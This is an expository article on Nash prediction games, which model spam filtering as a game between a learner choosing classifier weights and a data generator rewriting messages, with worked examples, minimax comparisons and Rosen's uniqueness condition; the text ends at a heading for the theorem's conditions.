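# Nash Prediction Games: When a Learner and an Adversary Have a Unique Equilibrium

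## Learning when an opponent changes the data

A Nash prediction game is a mathematical model of machine learning with an opponent. One player, the learner, chooses a classifier. The other, the data generator, chooses how to change the data the classifier will sort, without seeing the learner's choice. Each player tries to minimize its own loss. Michael Brückner, Christian Kanzow and Tobias Scheffer developed the theory between 2009 and 2012. Their main result gives conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

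The running example is email. A provider trains a spam filter on old messages, and spammers rewrite their mail to get past it. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) describes senders who design message templates to get low spam scores from popular filters, then pass them to botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send the finished messages. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) had already reported spammers adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation, then moving to new tricks once filters adapted.

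This breaks an assumption behind most learning methods, that the training data and the test data (the data that the classifier meets in use) come from the same probability distribution. Distributions also shift without an adversary. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, give the example of "hurricane", a word that may reliably indicate spam in the training data and then be missing from later mail. Methods for tracking such drift already existed in 2004, but as Dalvi and colleagues pointed out, they don't allow the change to depend on the classifier. Spam does depend on the classifier, because spammers change their messages again when the filter is retrained. Credit card fraud and network intrusion have the same structure. *Prediction Games*, Brückner's doctoral thesis (2012), gives the choice of drugs as another example, since viruses evolve resistance to whichever treatments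 a predictive model recommends.

### The classifier and its score

The theory deals with linear classifiers. A program turns each message into a list of numbers, its features $x$. In the simplest scheme there is one feature per word in the vocabulary, equal to 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier has one weight per feature, and the learner's move is to choose the vector of weights $w$. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the decision value $z = w^\top x$. The filter blocks a message if $z$ is positive and delivers it otherwise. The true label $y$ is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail.

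A loss function puts a number on how badly a decision value fits the true label. The obvious choice is to charge 1 for each error and 0 for each correct verdict, but finding the weights that minimize this count is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Practical methods minimize a better-behaved substitute. The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - yz)$, belongs to the support vector machine, and the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-yz})$, belongs to logistic regression. Suppose that a filter gives "refinance" a weight of 2, "meeting" a weight of −1.5 and "attached" a weight of −1, and that a spammer pads a message with the two innocent words:

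| Words in the spam message | Decision value | Verdict | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refinance | 2 | blocked | 0 | 0.13 |
| refinance, meeting | 0.5 | blocked | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| refinance, meeting, attached | −0.5 | delivered | 1.5 | 0.97 |

The hinge and logistic losses both start to rise before the message gets through, because they penalize correct classifications that are too close to the decision boundary. The hinge loss has a corner at $yz = 1$, while the logistic loss is smooth everywhere. This difference matters because the uniqueness proof differentiates each loss twice.

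Training also needs some guard against weights that fit the accidents of a particular sample. The usual guard is a regularizer, a penalty on large weights, so that the learner minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w^\top x_i, y_i) + \rho_L \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $n$ is the number of training messages and the regularization parameter $\rho_L$ sets the strength of the penalty. Regularization offers some protection against spammers too, since it spreads the weight over more words and a sender then has to change more of them. Globerson and Roweis considered this too generic, because the penalty takes no account of which changes would hurt a particular classifier.

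The expression above is convex for either loss, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any local minimum is therefore a global one. The squared penalty curves upward in every direction, so there is only one minimum, and a learner with fixed data has a single best $w$. When a second player changes the data to minimize a different objective, convexity of each player's problem no longer guarantees a single solution.

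Brückner and colleagues compare finished filters by their F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked mail that is spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks). If 120 spam messages arrive and a filter blocks 100 messages, 90 of them spam, its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.75 and its F-measure is about 0.82.

### The game

The contest between filters and spammers goes on for years, but Brückner models it as a series of separate one-shot games rather than one long repeated game. He argues that spammers typically rent a botnet to send a batch of mail and want each campaign to be profitable, so they won't sacrifice one round to learn something for the next.

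In a static game, each player commits to a move before seeing the other's. Brückner's example is a provider that filters its customers' outgoing mail. A sender who guesses wrongly about the filter will probably lose the account before they can adjust. The theory also assumes complete information, so each player knows which moves the other can make and how bad each outcome would be for the other. A spammer would know how much the provider minds losing a business letter, and the provider would know how much the spammer minds having an advertisement blocked.

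A pure strategy is a single move, such as one weight vector or one rewritten template. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over moves, such as when a provider randomly picks which of several filters to run each day. The games of 2009 to 2012 use only pure strategies.

Write $\theta_L(w, \dot{x})$ for the learner's cost when the learner plays $w$ and the data generator turns the training messages $x$ into $\dot{x}$, and $\theta_G(w, \dot{x})$ for the data generator's cost. (The letters avoid a trap in the original papers, which number the learner $+1$ in 2009 and $-1$ from 2011 on.) The game is zero-sum if $\theta_G = -\theta_L$, so that whatever a missed spam message costs the provider, the spammer gains exactly that much. The learner's minimax strategy is

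$$\arg\min_w \max_{\dot{x}} \theta_L(w, \dot{x}),$$

the filter that does least badly against the most damaging mail anyone could send. This makes sense in a zero-sum game. It also makes sense for a provider who knows nothing about the sender's aims, since it gives the lowest cost that the provider can guarantee.

Spammers mostly want to make money, and hurting the provider is a side effect. Dalvi and colleagues observed that a spammer won't alter a message so far that it stops helping to sell the product. A minimax filter may defend against messages altered that far, and may make more errors on the mail that people do send as a result.

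A Nash equilibrium replaces the most damaging opponent with a self-interested one. It is a pair $(w^*, \dot{x}^*)$ such that

$$\theta_L(w^*, \dot{x}^*) \le \theta_L(w, \dot{x}^*) \quad \text{and} \quad \theta_G(w^*, \dot{x}^*) \le \theta_G(w^*, \dot{x})$$

for every alternative $w$ and $\dot{x}$. In email terms, the provider has no better filter for the mail that senders are sending, and the senders have no better mail for that filter.

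In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a move, and the other (the follower) sees it and responds. Brückner's example is a security company that releases a filter to run on its customers' computers, where spammers can study it until the next release. The Nash learner treats $\dot{x}^*$ as fixed when comparing filters, while the Stackelberg learner has to work out how the spam would change in response to each filter and pick the one that does best after that change.

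### Why a single equilibrium matters

If a game has only one Nash equilibrium, and both players are rational and know both cost functions, each can calculate what the other will do without communicating. If one player plays the equilibrium, the other's best reply is to play it too. When there are two equilibria, a player can't use this reasoning to choose a move.

An invented example shows the damage. The data generator in these models represents all senders, honest and dishonest, but this example covers only newsletter senders. They can use format A or format B, and the provider can set the filter to accept only A, only B, or neither. If both sides choose A, the provider's loss is 1 and the senders' loss is 2. If both choose B, the losses are 2 and 1. If the filter accepts one format and the senders use the other, the newsletters are blocked and each side's loss is 10. If the filter accepts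 neither format, each side's loss is 4, whichever format the senders use.

Both A with A and B with B are Nash equilibria here. The provider prefers the first and the senders prefer the second, but if each plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both have a loss of 10. The provider would have had a loss of only 4 with the minimax strategy of trusting neither format. Brückner and Scheffer raised this worry in 2009 in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*. When players choose moves from different equilibria, the loss can be greater than under the minimax strategy, and without further assumptions there is no limit to how much greater.

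In later experiments, Brückner and colleagues ran their algorithms from different random starting points on samples of 400 emails. When regularization was strong enough to meet the conditions of their theorem, every run reached the same equilibrium. When they weakened it far enough, some runs failed to converge and others approached different equilibria. With regularization that weak, a provider and a spammer who each computed an equilibrium could easily get different ones.

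A unique equilibrium isn't enough to make the Nash strategy safe. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, add that the sender must be rational, must also play the equilibrium, and must have no information about the filter before writing the mail. A sender who accepts losses to harm the provider isn't rational in this sense, and one who probes the filter with test messages has such information. Only uniqueness can be settled mathematically, because it depends on the cost functions and the available moves rather than on how spammers behave.

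### From worst-case classifiers to the 2012 theory

Most of the work before 2009 used a minimax approach. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) assumed that the learner knows only the mean and covariance of each class, and minimized the largest probability of error that any distributions with those means and covariances could produce. Globerson and Roweis let an opponent delete up to $K$ features from each message, choosing those whose absence would hurt the classifier most, and showed that training against this opponent remains a tractable optimization problem. In a synthetic test, as they removed one highly informative feature from the test data with increasing probability, an ordinary support vector machine's error rose while their classifier's error stayed roughly constant. Dekel and Shamir's *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted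 Features* (2008) sought the same kind of robustness with linear programming and with an online method.

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues had already taken a different approach, giving the classifier and the adversary separate payoffs that need not be opposites. They named the Nash equilibrium as the natural solution but mostly set it aside. They proved that an equilibrium exists in a special case where each possible change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible, but left the existence and form of equilibria in general as an open question. The number of strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features, and the best known algorithms for finding an equilibrium took time exponential in the number of strategies. Dalvi and colleagues also thought it "highly unrealistic" to assume that the opponent plays optimally. So they instead computed one round of moves, in which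 the adversary finds the lowest-cost way past a standard filter that ignores it, and the classifier responds with the best filter against that move.

Brückner, Steffen Bickel and Scheffer studied the game in "Optimal spamming", a paper for a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments. By Brückner's account, the paper discussed how the solution depends on the players' cost functions and rationality. At the same workshop, Taylor and Fingal (2007), in *The War Against Spam*, described Google's filters as already catching the overwhelming majority of spam, with so few false alarms that users rarely felt they needed to check the spam folder.

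The 2009 paper by Brückner and Scheffer returned to the question that Dalvi and colleagues had left open, but for a narrower class of games. In these games, the learner chooses weights and the adversary chooses changes to the data, both from continuous ranges. If the cost functions are convex, one can search for an equilibrium by following gradients instead of listing every strategy. The paper gave a theorem on when the equilibrium is unique, presented algorithms for finding it, and tested them on email. Kanzow later found an error in the theorem's proof.

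In their 2011 paper, Brückner and Scheffer turned to a sender who sees the filter first, but they still cited the 2009 conditions for a unique Nash equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues replaced the 2009 theorem in an article published in September 2012, so that article is the better source for the conditions. The new theorem requires the two players' losses to have the same curvature and their regularization to be strong enough. They also added a second algorithm and a version of the game modelled on the support vector machine.

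## The two players, their moves and their costs

Each player in a Nash prediction game pays for its losses on the messages and for the size of its own move. Brückner and colleagues write the two costs as

$$\theta_L(w,\dot{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\,\ell_L(w^\top \dot{x}_i, y_i) + \rho_L \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

$$\theta_G(w,\dot{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{G,i}\,\ell_G(w^\top \dot{x}_i, y_i) + \rho_G \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \dot{x}_i - x_i\rVert^2.$$

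Here $x_i$ is a training message, $y_i$ is its label, and $\dot{x}_i$ is its transformed instance, the version the data generator would send in its place. The first line is the usual training objective for a linear classifier, except that the loss is computed on $\dot{x}_i$ instead of $x_i$. Both players' losses depend on the decision value $w^\top \dot{x}_i$, so each player's cost depends on both moves. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, restate the game and point out that the decision value is linear in either player's move. So if the loss is convex, each player's problem is convex when the other's move is fixed.

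The cost factors $c_{L,i}$ and $c_{G,i}$ are positive weights that sum to 1 for each player, and they allow a message to matter more to one player than to the other. In one of their 2009 experiments, Brückner and Scheffer assumed that a provider deletes detected spam after a while but has to store everything else, so they weighted the provider's loss on each message by its file size. The spammer's weight was 1 for every spam message, regardless of size, and 0 for legitimate mail. Without such information, the natural choice is $1/n$ for every message and both players.

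The last term of $\theta_G$, the transformation cost, represents the damage that rewriting does to what the message was meant to convey. Because it squares the distance, changing one feature by 2 adds as much to the cost as changing four features by 1 each. It also weights all features equally, although a spammer would presumably rather lose a greeting than the name of the product. As $\rho_G$ grows, the same change adds more to the cost, and the learner's problem approaches ordinary training on the old mail.

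### Old messages in place of future ones

The provider's real goal is a low average loss on future mail. Neither player can compute this average, because it depends on an unknown future distribution. Brückner considered modelling the uncertainty explicitly, as a game with probabilities over the possible distributions, but decided this would complicate the model too much.

The theory uses the old sample instead. Suppose that spammers replace one template with another. The transformed instances are the spam messages the learner already has, as they would have looked under the new template. The test data are different messages, which people will write and send after both players have committed to their moves.

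Even a learner that predicted the change of template perfectly could still fit chance patterns in its old sample. Brückner and colleagues give this as the reason for the penalty on $w$, which isn't part of the learner's theoretical cost on future mail. The data generator's theoretical cost does include the transformation cost, because rewriting messages is a real expense.

### One player for all senders

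Brückner justifies treating all senders, honest or not, as one player by arguing that they don't compete with each other. They all want delivery, and one sender's success doesn't come at another's expense. (He merges all the filter providers into one learner on similar grounds.)

This simplification is less restrictive than it might seem. With the squared-distance penalty, $\theta_G$ is a sum with one term per message, and changing one message doesn't affect the other terms. Brückner and colleagues show that the game has the same equilibria as a game with a separate sender for each of the $n$ messages. A spammer who imitates newsletters harms newsletter senders only through the filter, which every sender treats as fixed in a Nash equilibrium.

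The learner's interests align with those of honest senders but conflict with those of spammers. In Nash logistic regression (NLR), where both players use logistic losses, the learner's loss is $\log(1+e^{-yz})$ for decision value $z$ and label $y$. The data generator's loss is $\log(1+e^{z})$ whatever the label, because any sender loses when the filter blocks a message. For a legitimate message, $y=-1$ and the two losses are identical. If the filter gives such a message a value of 2, both players lose 2.13. For a spam message ($y=+1$) with the same value, the learner loses only 0.13 while the data generator still loses 2.13.

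Even on spam, the losses aren't exact opposites, since they add up to 1.39 at $z=0$ and 2.25 at $z=2$ rather than zero.

### A game with one message

The smallest example has one spam message, one feature and one weight. Let $x=2$, which could be the number of times the message uses the word "refinance", and let $\rho_L=\rho_G=1$. With a single message both cost factors are 1, so the costs are

$$\theta_L = \log(1+e^{-w\dot{x}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2, \qquad \theta_G = \log(1+e^{w\dot{x}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\dot{x}-2)^2.$$

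Each player minimizes over its own move. Differentiating $\theta_L$ with respect to $w$ and $\theta_G$ with respect to $\dot{x}$, and setting both derivatives to zero, gives

$$-\frac{\dot{x}}{1+e^{w\dot{x}}} + w = 0, \qquad \frac{w}{1+e^{-w\dot{x}}} + (\dot{x}-2) = 0,$$

or equivalently

$$w = \frac{\dot{x}}{1+e^{w\dot{x}}}, \qquad \dot{x} = 2 - \frac{w}{1+e^{-w\dot{x}}}.$$

Each cost is strictly convex in the player's own move, so these conditions pick out minima.

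A learner who ignores the sender sets $\dot{x}=2$ and solves only the first equation, which gives $w \approx 0.521$. At a Nash equilibrium both equations hold, and solving them numerically gives $w \approx 0.502$ and $\dot{x} \approx 1.651$. As a check, $w\dot{x} \approx 0.829$ and $e^{0.829} \approx 2.291$, so the first equation gives $1.651/3.291 \approx 0.502$ and the second gives $2 - 0.502 \times 2.291/3.291 \approx 1.651$.

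The learner's cost at the equilibrium is $0.362 + 0.126 \approx 0.488$, where the first number is the loss and the second is the penalty. The sender's cost is $1.191 + 0.061 \approx 1.252$. These regularization parameters only just satisfy the 2012 condition for a unique equilibrium.

The sender cuts the suspicious feature by about a sixth, and the filter still blocks the message, since $w\dot{x}$ is positive. Bringing the decision value down to zero would mean removing the feature entirely, at a total cost to the sender of 2.693. The sender settles for a less suspicious message because the logistic loss rewards any reduction in the score, even one that doesn't change the verdict. (A real spammer gets nothing for a message that is only narrowly blocked. This is a price of replacing the error count with a smooth loss.)

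The learner's adjustment is even smaller, about 4% of the weight. A learner that ignored the sender would expect a cost of 0.438 but incur 0.489 against the equilibrium message. Playing the equilibrium weight reduces this only to 0.488. Nearly all of the increase comes from the change in the message, and with a single feature the learner has no other evidence to use.

### Which messages can change

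With many messages and equal cost factors, the sender's condition in NLR becomes

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i - \frac{1}{\rho_G}\cdot\frac{w}{1+e^{-w^\top\dot{x}_i}}.$$

Every message moves directly against the weight vector, losing suspicious words and gaining innocent ones. How far it moves depends on its decision value $z$ through the fraction $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is 0.98 when $z = 4$ and 0.02 when $z = -4$. Mail that the filter already scores as clearly legitimate therefore hardly moves.

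Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 experiments didn't rely on this. They held legitimate mail fixed, on the grounds that spammers can only alter spam, and let each feature of a spam message change by at most half its value. Word features were all 0 or 1, so the feature for an absent word had to stay at 0. The simulated spammer could therefore reduce the values of existing words but couldn't add new ones, even though adding innocent words was a standard trick.

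The 2012 version drops both restrictions. Any message may change in any direction, and the transformation cost is nearly all that keeps changes small. (The proof still needs a bounded set of moves, but the bound can be arbitrarily large.) Brückner and colleagues measured how the equilibrium changed 200 spam and 200 legitimate training messages. At the NLR equilibrium on mail from an email provider, each spam message gained an average of 22.5 words and lost 31.2. Legitimate messages gained 0.7 and lost 1.0, and on three other collections both figures for legitimate messages were 0.4 or less. This fits the researchers' view that most honest senders, with the possible exception of newsletter senders, don't rewrite their mail to get past filters. The measurements check how the model behaves and don't show that real spammers make these changes.

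The word counts also add up fractional changes, but a real message either contains a word or doesn't. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) object that the 2009 and 2011 models require unrestricted feature spaces and strongly restrict the loss function and the form of the evasion cost. "Unrestricted" is too strong for the 2009 paper, which allows limits on each feature, but its moves must form a continuous range. Brückner and colleagues acknowledge the problem for yes-or-no features. They expect that allowing fractions will typically make the learner more defensive than is optimal, but less defensive than a worst-case learner.

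The one-message game behaves this way if the sender can use "refinance" only a whole number of times. Against $w=0.521$, the sender's cost is 1.345 for using the word twice and 1.487 for using it once. The sender therefore leaves the message at two uses, and $w=0.521$ is the learner's best reply to that message. In the continuous model, the learner chooses 0.502 instead, to guard against a change that the sender wouldn't make here.

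### When it is rational to play the equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues argue that playing a Nash equilibrium is rational only if four assumptions hold:

1. Both players move simultaneously.
2. Both players know both cost functions and both sets of available moves.
3. Both players are rational, in the sense of minimizing their own costs.
4. The game has a unique Nash equilibrium.

Whether the first assumption holds depends heavily on the application. It is plausible for the outgoing-mail filter, where the provider also has little time to react because other providers may block its server if spam gets out. It fails if the sender can learn about the filter before writing the message.

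The second assumption is more demanding than it looks because the cost functions contain the training messages. A sender who fully knew these functions would know the provider's mail sample and how much weight the provider gives each message. When Brückner and colleagues simulated a sender who plays the equilibrium, they instead gave the sender a separate sample of 400 emails from the same period. This is more realistic, but it means the two sides were solving slightly different games.

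The conclusion also doesn't follow from the four assumptions alone. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Brandenburger and Aumann, 1995) shows that two players' beliefs form an equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture, meaning what the other expects them to do. None of the four assumptions concerns conjectures. A unique equilibrium is an obvious thing to expect, but uniqueness alone doesn't guarantee that the players expect it.

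In the one-message game, the players can close this gap by reasoning about each other. A sender who expects the naive weight of 0.521 would choose $\dot{x} \approx 1.635$, and a learner who foresees this would choose $w \approx 0.5005$. The sender's best reply to that weight is about 1.652, and the learner's best reply to that is about 0.502. After these two rounds, the players are within about a thousandth of the equilibrium. Larger games with weaker regularization may not converge this way.

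### Why minimax is too pessimistic

The minimax learner doesn't need to know any of this about the sender, but it prepares for a worst-case opponent who may not exist. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. The victims lose roughly $100 for every dollar the spammers and merchants take in, so spam is clearly not a simple transfer of money.

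The case for minimax depends on whether the most damaging message is also the most profitable one, not just on the ratio of the spammer's gain to the victims' loss. If every spammer's gain were exactly a hundredth of the victims' loss, a spammer would still want to do as much damage as possible, and minimax would be the right strategy. But the most damaging message often isn't the most profitable, because an unreadable advertisement doesn't sell anything.

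The one-message game makes the difference concrete. If the sender can choose any $\dot{x}$ at all, the minimax learner has to set $w=0$, because any other weight allows an unlimited loss. The filter then ignores its only feature and the learner's cost is 0.693, well above the 0.488 at equilibrium. With the 2009 limits, $\dot{x}$ must lie between 1 and 3. The minimax learner prepares for $\dot{x}=1$ and chooses $w \approx 0.401$. The table gives the learner's cost for three filters against three versions of the message:

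| Filter | Unchanged, $\dot{x}=2$ | Equilibrium, $\dot{x}=1.651$ | Most damaging, $\dot{x}=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the sender, $w=0.521$ | 0.4379 | 0.4886 | 0.6020 |
| Nash, $w=0.502$ | 0.4382 | 0.4883 | 0.5993 |
| Minimax, $w=0.401$ | 0.4509 | 0.4964 | 0.5930 |

Each filter does better than the other two against the message it was designed for. The minimax filter does worse than the others in the first two columns and slightly better in the third. But a self-interested sender has no reason to choose the third column. Against the minimax filter, the sender's cost would be 1.414 if it cut the feature to 1, and 1.173 if it left the message unchanged.

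Much of the pessimism comes from ignoring the data generator's penalty for changing the data. Brückner and Scheffer (2009) also consider antagonistic losses, where the data generator's loss is the exact negative of the learner's. Even then the game isn't zero-sum, because each player also has its own penalty. Brückner and Scheffer prove that if such a game has a unique Nash equilibrium, it is the minimax solution when the objective is the learner's loss plus the learner's penalty, minus the data generator's penalty. The opponent in that problem tries to do as much damage as possible, but is penalized for changing the data.

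## Conditions for an equilibrium to exist and be unique

The one-message game has an equilibrium at $w \approx 0.502$ and $\dot{x} \approx 1.651$. Finding it numerically doesn't show that it is the only one, or that larger prediction games have an equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues prove existence under fairly mild assumptions. Proving uniqueness takes a longer argument, because uniqueness depends on how each player's incentives shift when the other player changes its move.

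### When an equilibrium exists

Write $\Omega_L(w)$ for the learner's penalty and $\Omega_G(x, \dot{x})$ for the transformation cost, both without the factors $\rho_L$ and $\rho_G$. So far both have been squared lengths, but the theory allows other choices. An equilibrium exists if three assumptions hold:

1. Both losses are convex in the decision value, and their second derivatives exist and are continuous.
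2. Both regularizers are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upward in every direction by at least some fixed positive amount, and their second derivatives are continuous too.
3. Each player's set of available moves is non-empty, convex and compact. A convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A compact set, for vectors of numbers, is one that is bounded and includes its boundary.

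Brückner explains the idea with two players who each choose a number between 0 and 1. Their choices can be plotted in a square, with the learner's move along the bottom and the data generator's move up the side. Strong convexity gives the learner exactly one best reply to each move by the data generator, and this reply changes without jumps, so the learner's best replies form an unbroken curve from the bottom edge of the square to the top. The data generator's best replies form an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right. The curves must cross, and at a crossing each move is the best reply to the other.

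In higher dimensions, the same argument uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The function that takes each pair of moves to the pair of best replies to them is continuous and maps a compact convex set into itself. It therefore leaves at least one pair unchanged, and that pair is an equilibrium.

The assumption about losses rules out a loss that only counts errors. Suppose that in the one-message game the learner's loss is 1 if the spam gets through and 0 if the filter blocks it, plus the usual penalty on $w$. Against $\dot{x}=2$, any positive weight blocks the message, so the learner can always reduce the penalty by halving the weight. But a weight of zero lets the message through. The learner therefore has no best reply, and there is no equilibrium without best replies.

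The plain hinge loss is convex and continuous, which is all the existence argument requires of a loss. Brückner and colleagues exclude it only because of their uniqueness proof.

The usual squared penalties satisfy the second assumption, but a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights doesn't, because it has corners and is linear everywhere else. That penalty is popular because it sets many weights to exactly zero.

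The requirement that the players' action sets be bounded is mostly a formality. In NLR, the learner can always choose $w=0$ for a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, so the penalty on its best reply is never larger than that, which gives $\lVert w\rVert^2 \le 1.386/\rho_L$. This bound also limits how far any sender wants to move a message. A large enough ball therefore contains every best reply, and restricting the players to it doesn't change their best replies.

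Requiring the set of available moves to be convex excludes features that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose that a spammer must use exactly one of the words "refinance" and "remortgage", that the old message says "refinance", and that $\rho_L=1$ and $\rho_G=0.1$. The learner's best reply to "refinance" is a weight of 0.401 on that word and 0 on the other. The sender's cost is then 0.914 for keeping the word and 0.793 for switching, so the sender switches. When the learner moves its weight to "remortgage", the sender's cost is 1.014 for staying and 0.693 for switching back, so it switches back. The cycle repeats, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If the sender could mix the two words in any proportion within the message, there would be an equilibrium with about 0.64 of "refinance" and 0.36 of "remortgage".

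### Rosen's condition

A strictly convex function of one variable has at most one minimum, because its slope keeps increasing and can be zero only once. *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) gives a similar condition for games with several players, which rules out more than one equilibrium. Rosen's players maximize payoffs, so the signs below are reversed for players who minimize costs.

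Take each player's gradient with respect to its own move, multiply it by a positive constant, and stack the results into one vector. This is the pseudo-gradient. It isn't the gradient of any single function, because each block comes from a different player's cost. Write $a$ and $b$ for two complete lists of moves, one move per player, and $g_r$ for the pseudo-gradient with weights $r$. Rosen's condition is that some choice of positive weights gives

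$$\bigl(g_r(a)-g_r(b)\bigr)^\top (a-b) > 0 \quad \text{whenever } a \ne b.$$

When the players move from $b$ to $a$, their stacked slopes must on balance increase in the direction of the move. This is the many-player version of requiring a function's slope to keep increasing.

This condition rules out a second equilibrium. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are two different equilibria. At $a$, no player can reduce its cost by moving a little towards its part of $b$, so $g_r(a)^\top(b-a) \ge 0$. Likewise, $g_r(b)^\top(a-b) \ge 0$. Adding these gives $(g_r(a)-g_r(b))^\top(a-b) \le 0$, which contradicts the condition.

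Checking Rosen's condition directly for every pair of points is impractical, so one looks at derivatives instead. The pseudo-Jacobian $J_r$ is the matrix of derivatives of the pseudo-gradient. If it is positive definite everywhere, meaning that $d^\top J_r d > 0$ for every non-zero vector $d$, then Rosen's condition holds. The matrix usually isn't symmetric, but $d^\top J_r d$ depends only on $J_r + J_r^\top$, so it is enough to check that this symmetric matrix is positive definite everywhere.

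In the one-message game with both weights equal to 1, the pseudo-Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} \ell''\dot{x}^2+\rho_L & \ell'' w\dot{x}+\ell'_L \\ \ell'' w\dot{x}+\ell'_G & \ell'' w^2+\rho_G \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\ell'_L$ and $\ell'_G$ are the slopes of the two losses at the decision value $z = w\dot{x}$, and $\ell''$ is their second derivative, which is the same for both players. At the equilibrium this comes to

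$$J \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.577 & -0.129 \\ 0.871 & 1.053 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries measure how strongly each player's slope responds to its own move, and the other two measure responses to the opponent's move. A more suspicious message makes the learner's best weight larger (the $-0.129$), while a larger weight makes the sender's best message less suspicious (the $0.871$). These two entries have opposite signs, so they partly cancel, and their average is 0.371. The matrix is positive definite at this pair of moves, since $1.577 \times 1.053 \approx 1.66$ is well above $0.371^2 \approx 0.14$. Uniqueness requires the same result at every pair of moves.

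Convexity in each player's own move constrains only the diagonal of the matrix in Rosen's condition. *Concave Pro-rata Games* (2023) studies games in which players share a payout in proportion to what they put in, and shows that these can fail the condition even when the payout function is strictly concave and differentiable. The condition can also be hard to prove. *Equilibria of Fully Decentralized Learning in Networked Systems* (2023) uses the same matrix test for cost-minimizing players. In extensive numerical tests, the matrix was positive definite for every tested game of one type, but the paper has no general proof and leaves uniqueness for that type as a conjecture. The 2012 theorem is useful because it replaces a test at infinitely many points with conditions that one can check directly from the losses and the parameters.

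### Splitting the pseudo-Jacobian into three parts

Brückner and colleagues work with the equivalent game in which each of the $n$ messages has its own sender. This gives the proof more freedom, because each sender has its own weight $r_i$ in the pseudo-gradient:

$$g_r(w,\dot{x}) = \begin{pmatrix} r_0\nabla_w\theta_L \\ r_1\nabla_{\dot{x}_1}\theta_G \\ \vdots \\ r_n\nabla_{\dot{x}_n}\theta_G \end{pmatrix}.$$

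The proof uses the weights $r_0=1$ and $r_i = c_{L,i}/c_{G,i}$, so a message that matters twice as much to the learner as to the data generator gets a weight of 2. These weights are used only in the proof and don't affect how either player plays. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) proves uniqueness through Rosen's theorem with every weight equal to 1. In a prediction game, equal weights work only if both players use the same cost factors.

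The pseudo-Jacobian $J_r$ is positive definite if $d^\top J_r d$ is positive for every non-zero $d = (u, v_1, \dots, v_n)$, where $u$ is a change in the weight vector and $v_i$ is a change in the $i$-th message. Brückner and colleagues write $J_r$ as a sum of three matrices, so $d^\top J_r d$ is a sum of three terms.

**Curvature.** The part with the second derivatives of the losses contributes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\,\ell''_i\,\bigl(u^\top\dot{x}_i + w^\top v_i\bigr)^2.$$

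This is never negative, because convex losses have $\ell''_i \ge 0$. It is a sum of squares because this choice of $r_i$ multiplies the data generator's second derivative for message $i$ by $c_{L,i}$ instead of $c_{G,i}$, which matches the learner's term as long as the two losses have equal second derivatives.

However, the curvature part can't make the whole matrix positive definite, because it is zero for $u=-w$ and $v_i=\dot{x}_i$. This choice shrinks the filter's weights and enlarges the features of every message in the same proportion. To first order, no decision value changes, so the curvature of the losses has no effect, and only the regularizers penalize this change.

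**Slopes.** Let $\lambda_L$ be the smallest amount by which $\Omega_L$ curves upward, over all directions and all available moves, and define $\lambda_G$ in the same way for $\Omega_G$. (Formally, these are the smallest eigenvalues of the regularizers' matrices of second derivatives.) The slopes of the losses and this guaranteed minimum of curvature contribute

$$\rho_L\lambda_L\lVert u\rVert^2 + \rho_G\lambda_G\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\lVert v_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\,(\ell'_{L,i}+\ell'_{G,i})\,u^\top v_i.$$

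The regularizers make the first two terms positive, but the last can be negative. Brückner and colleagues find out when the total is positive by calculating the eigenvalues of a symmetric version of this part. Completing the square gives the same answer. For a fixed $u$, the changes $v_i$ that make the expression smallest leave

$$\lVert u\rVert^2\left(\rho_L\lambda_L - \frac{1}{4\rho_G\lambda_G}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}c_{G,i}\,(\ell'_{L,i}+\ell'_{G,i})^2\right).$$

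The slope part is therefore positive definite exactly when

$$\rho_L\rho_G\lambda_L\lambda_G > \frac14\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}c_{G,i}\,(\ell'_{L,i}+\ell'_{G,i})^2.$$

The remaining contribution comes from any curvature the regularizers have beyond the minimum. It is zero for the squared penalties, which curve equally in every direction. For other regularizers, it can't be negative if the players have equal cost factors or if each message has a separate transformation cost.

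Adding positive semidefinite matrices (meaning that $d^\top J_r d$ is never negative) to a positive definite matrix gives a positive definite matrix. Strong enough regularization makes the slope part positive definite, and the other two parts are positive semidefinite, so Rosen's condition holds and the equilibrium is unique.

### The theorem's three conditions

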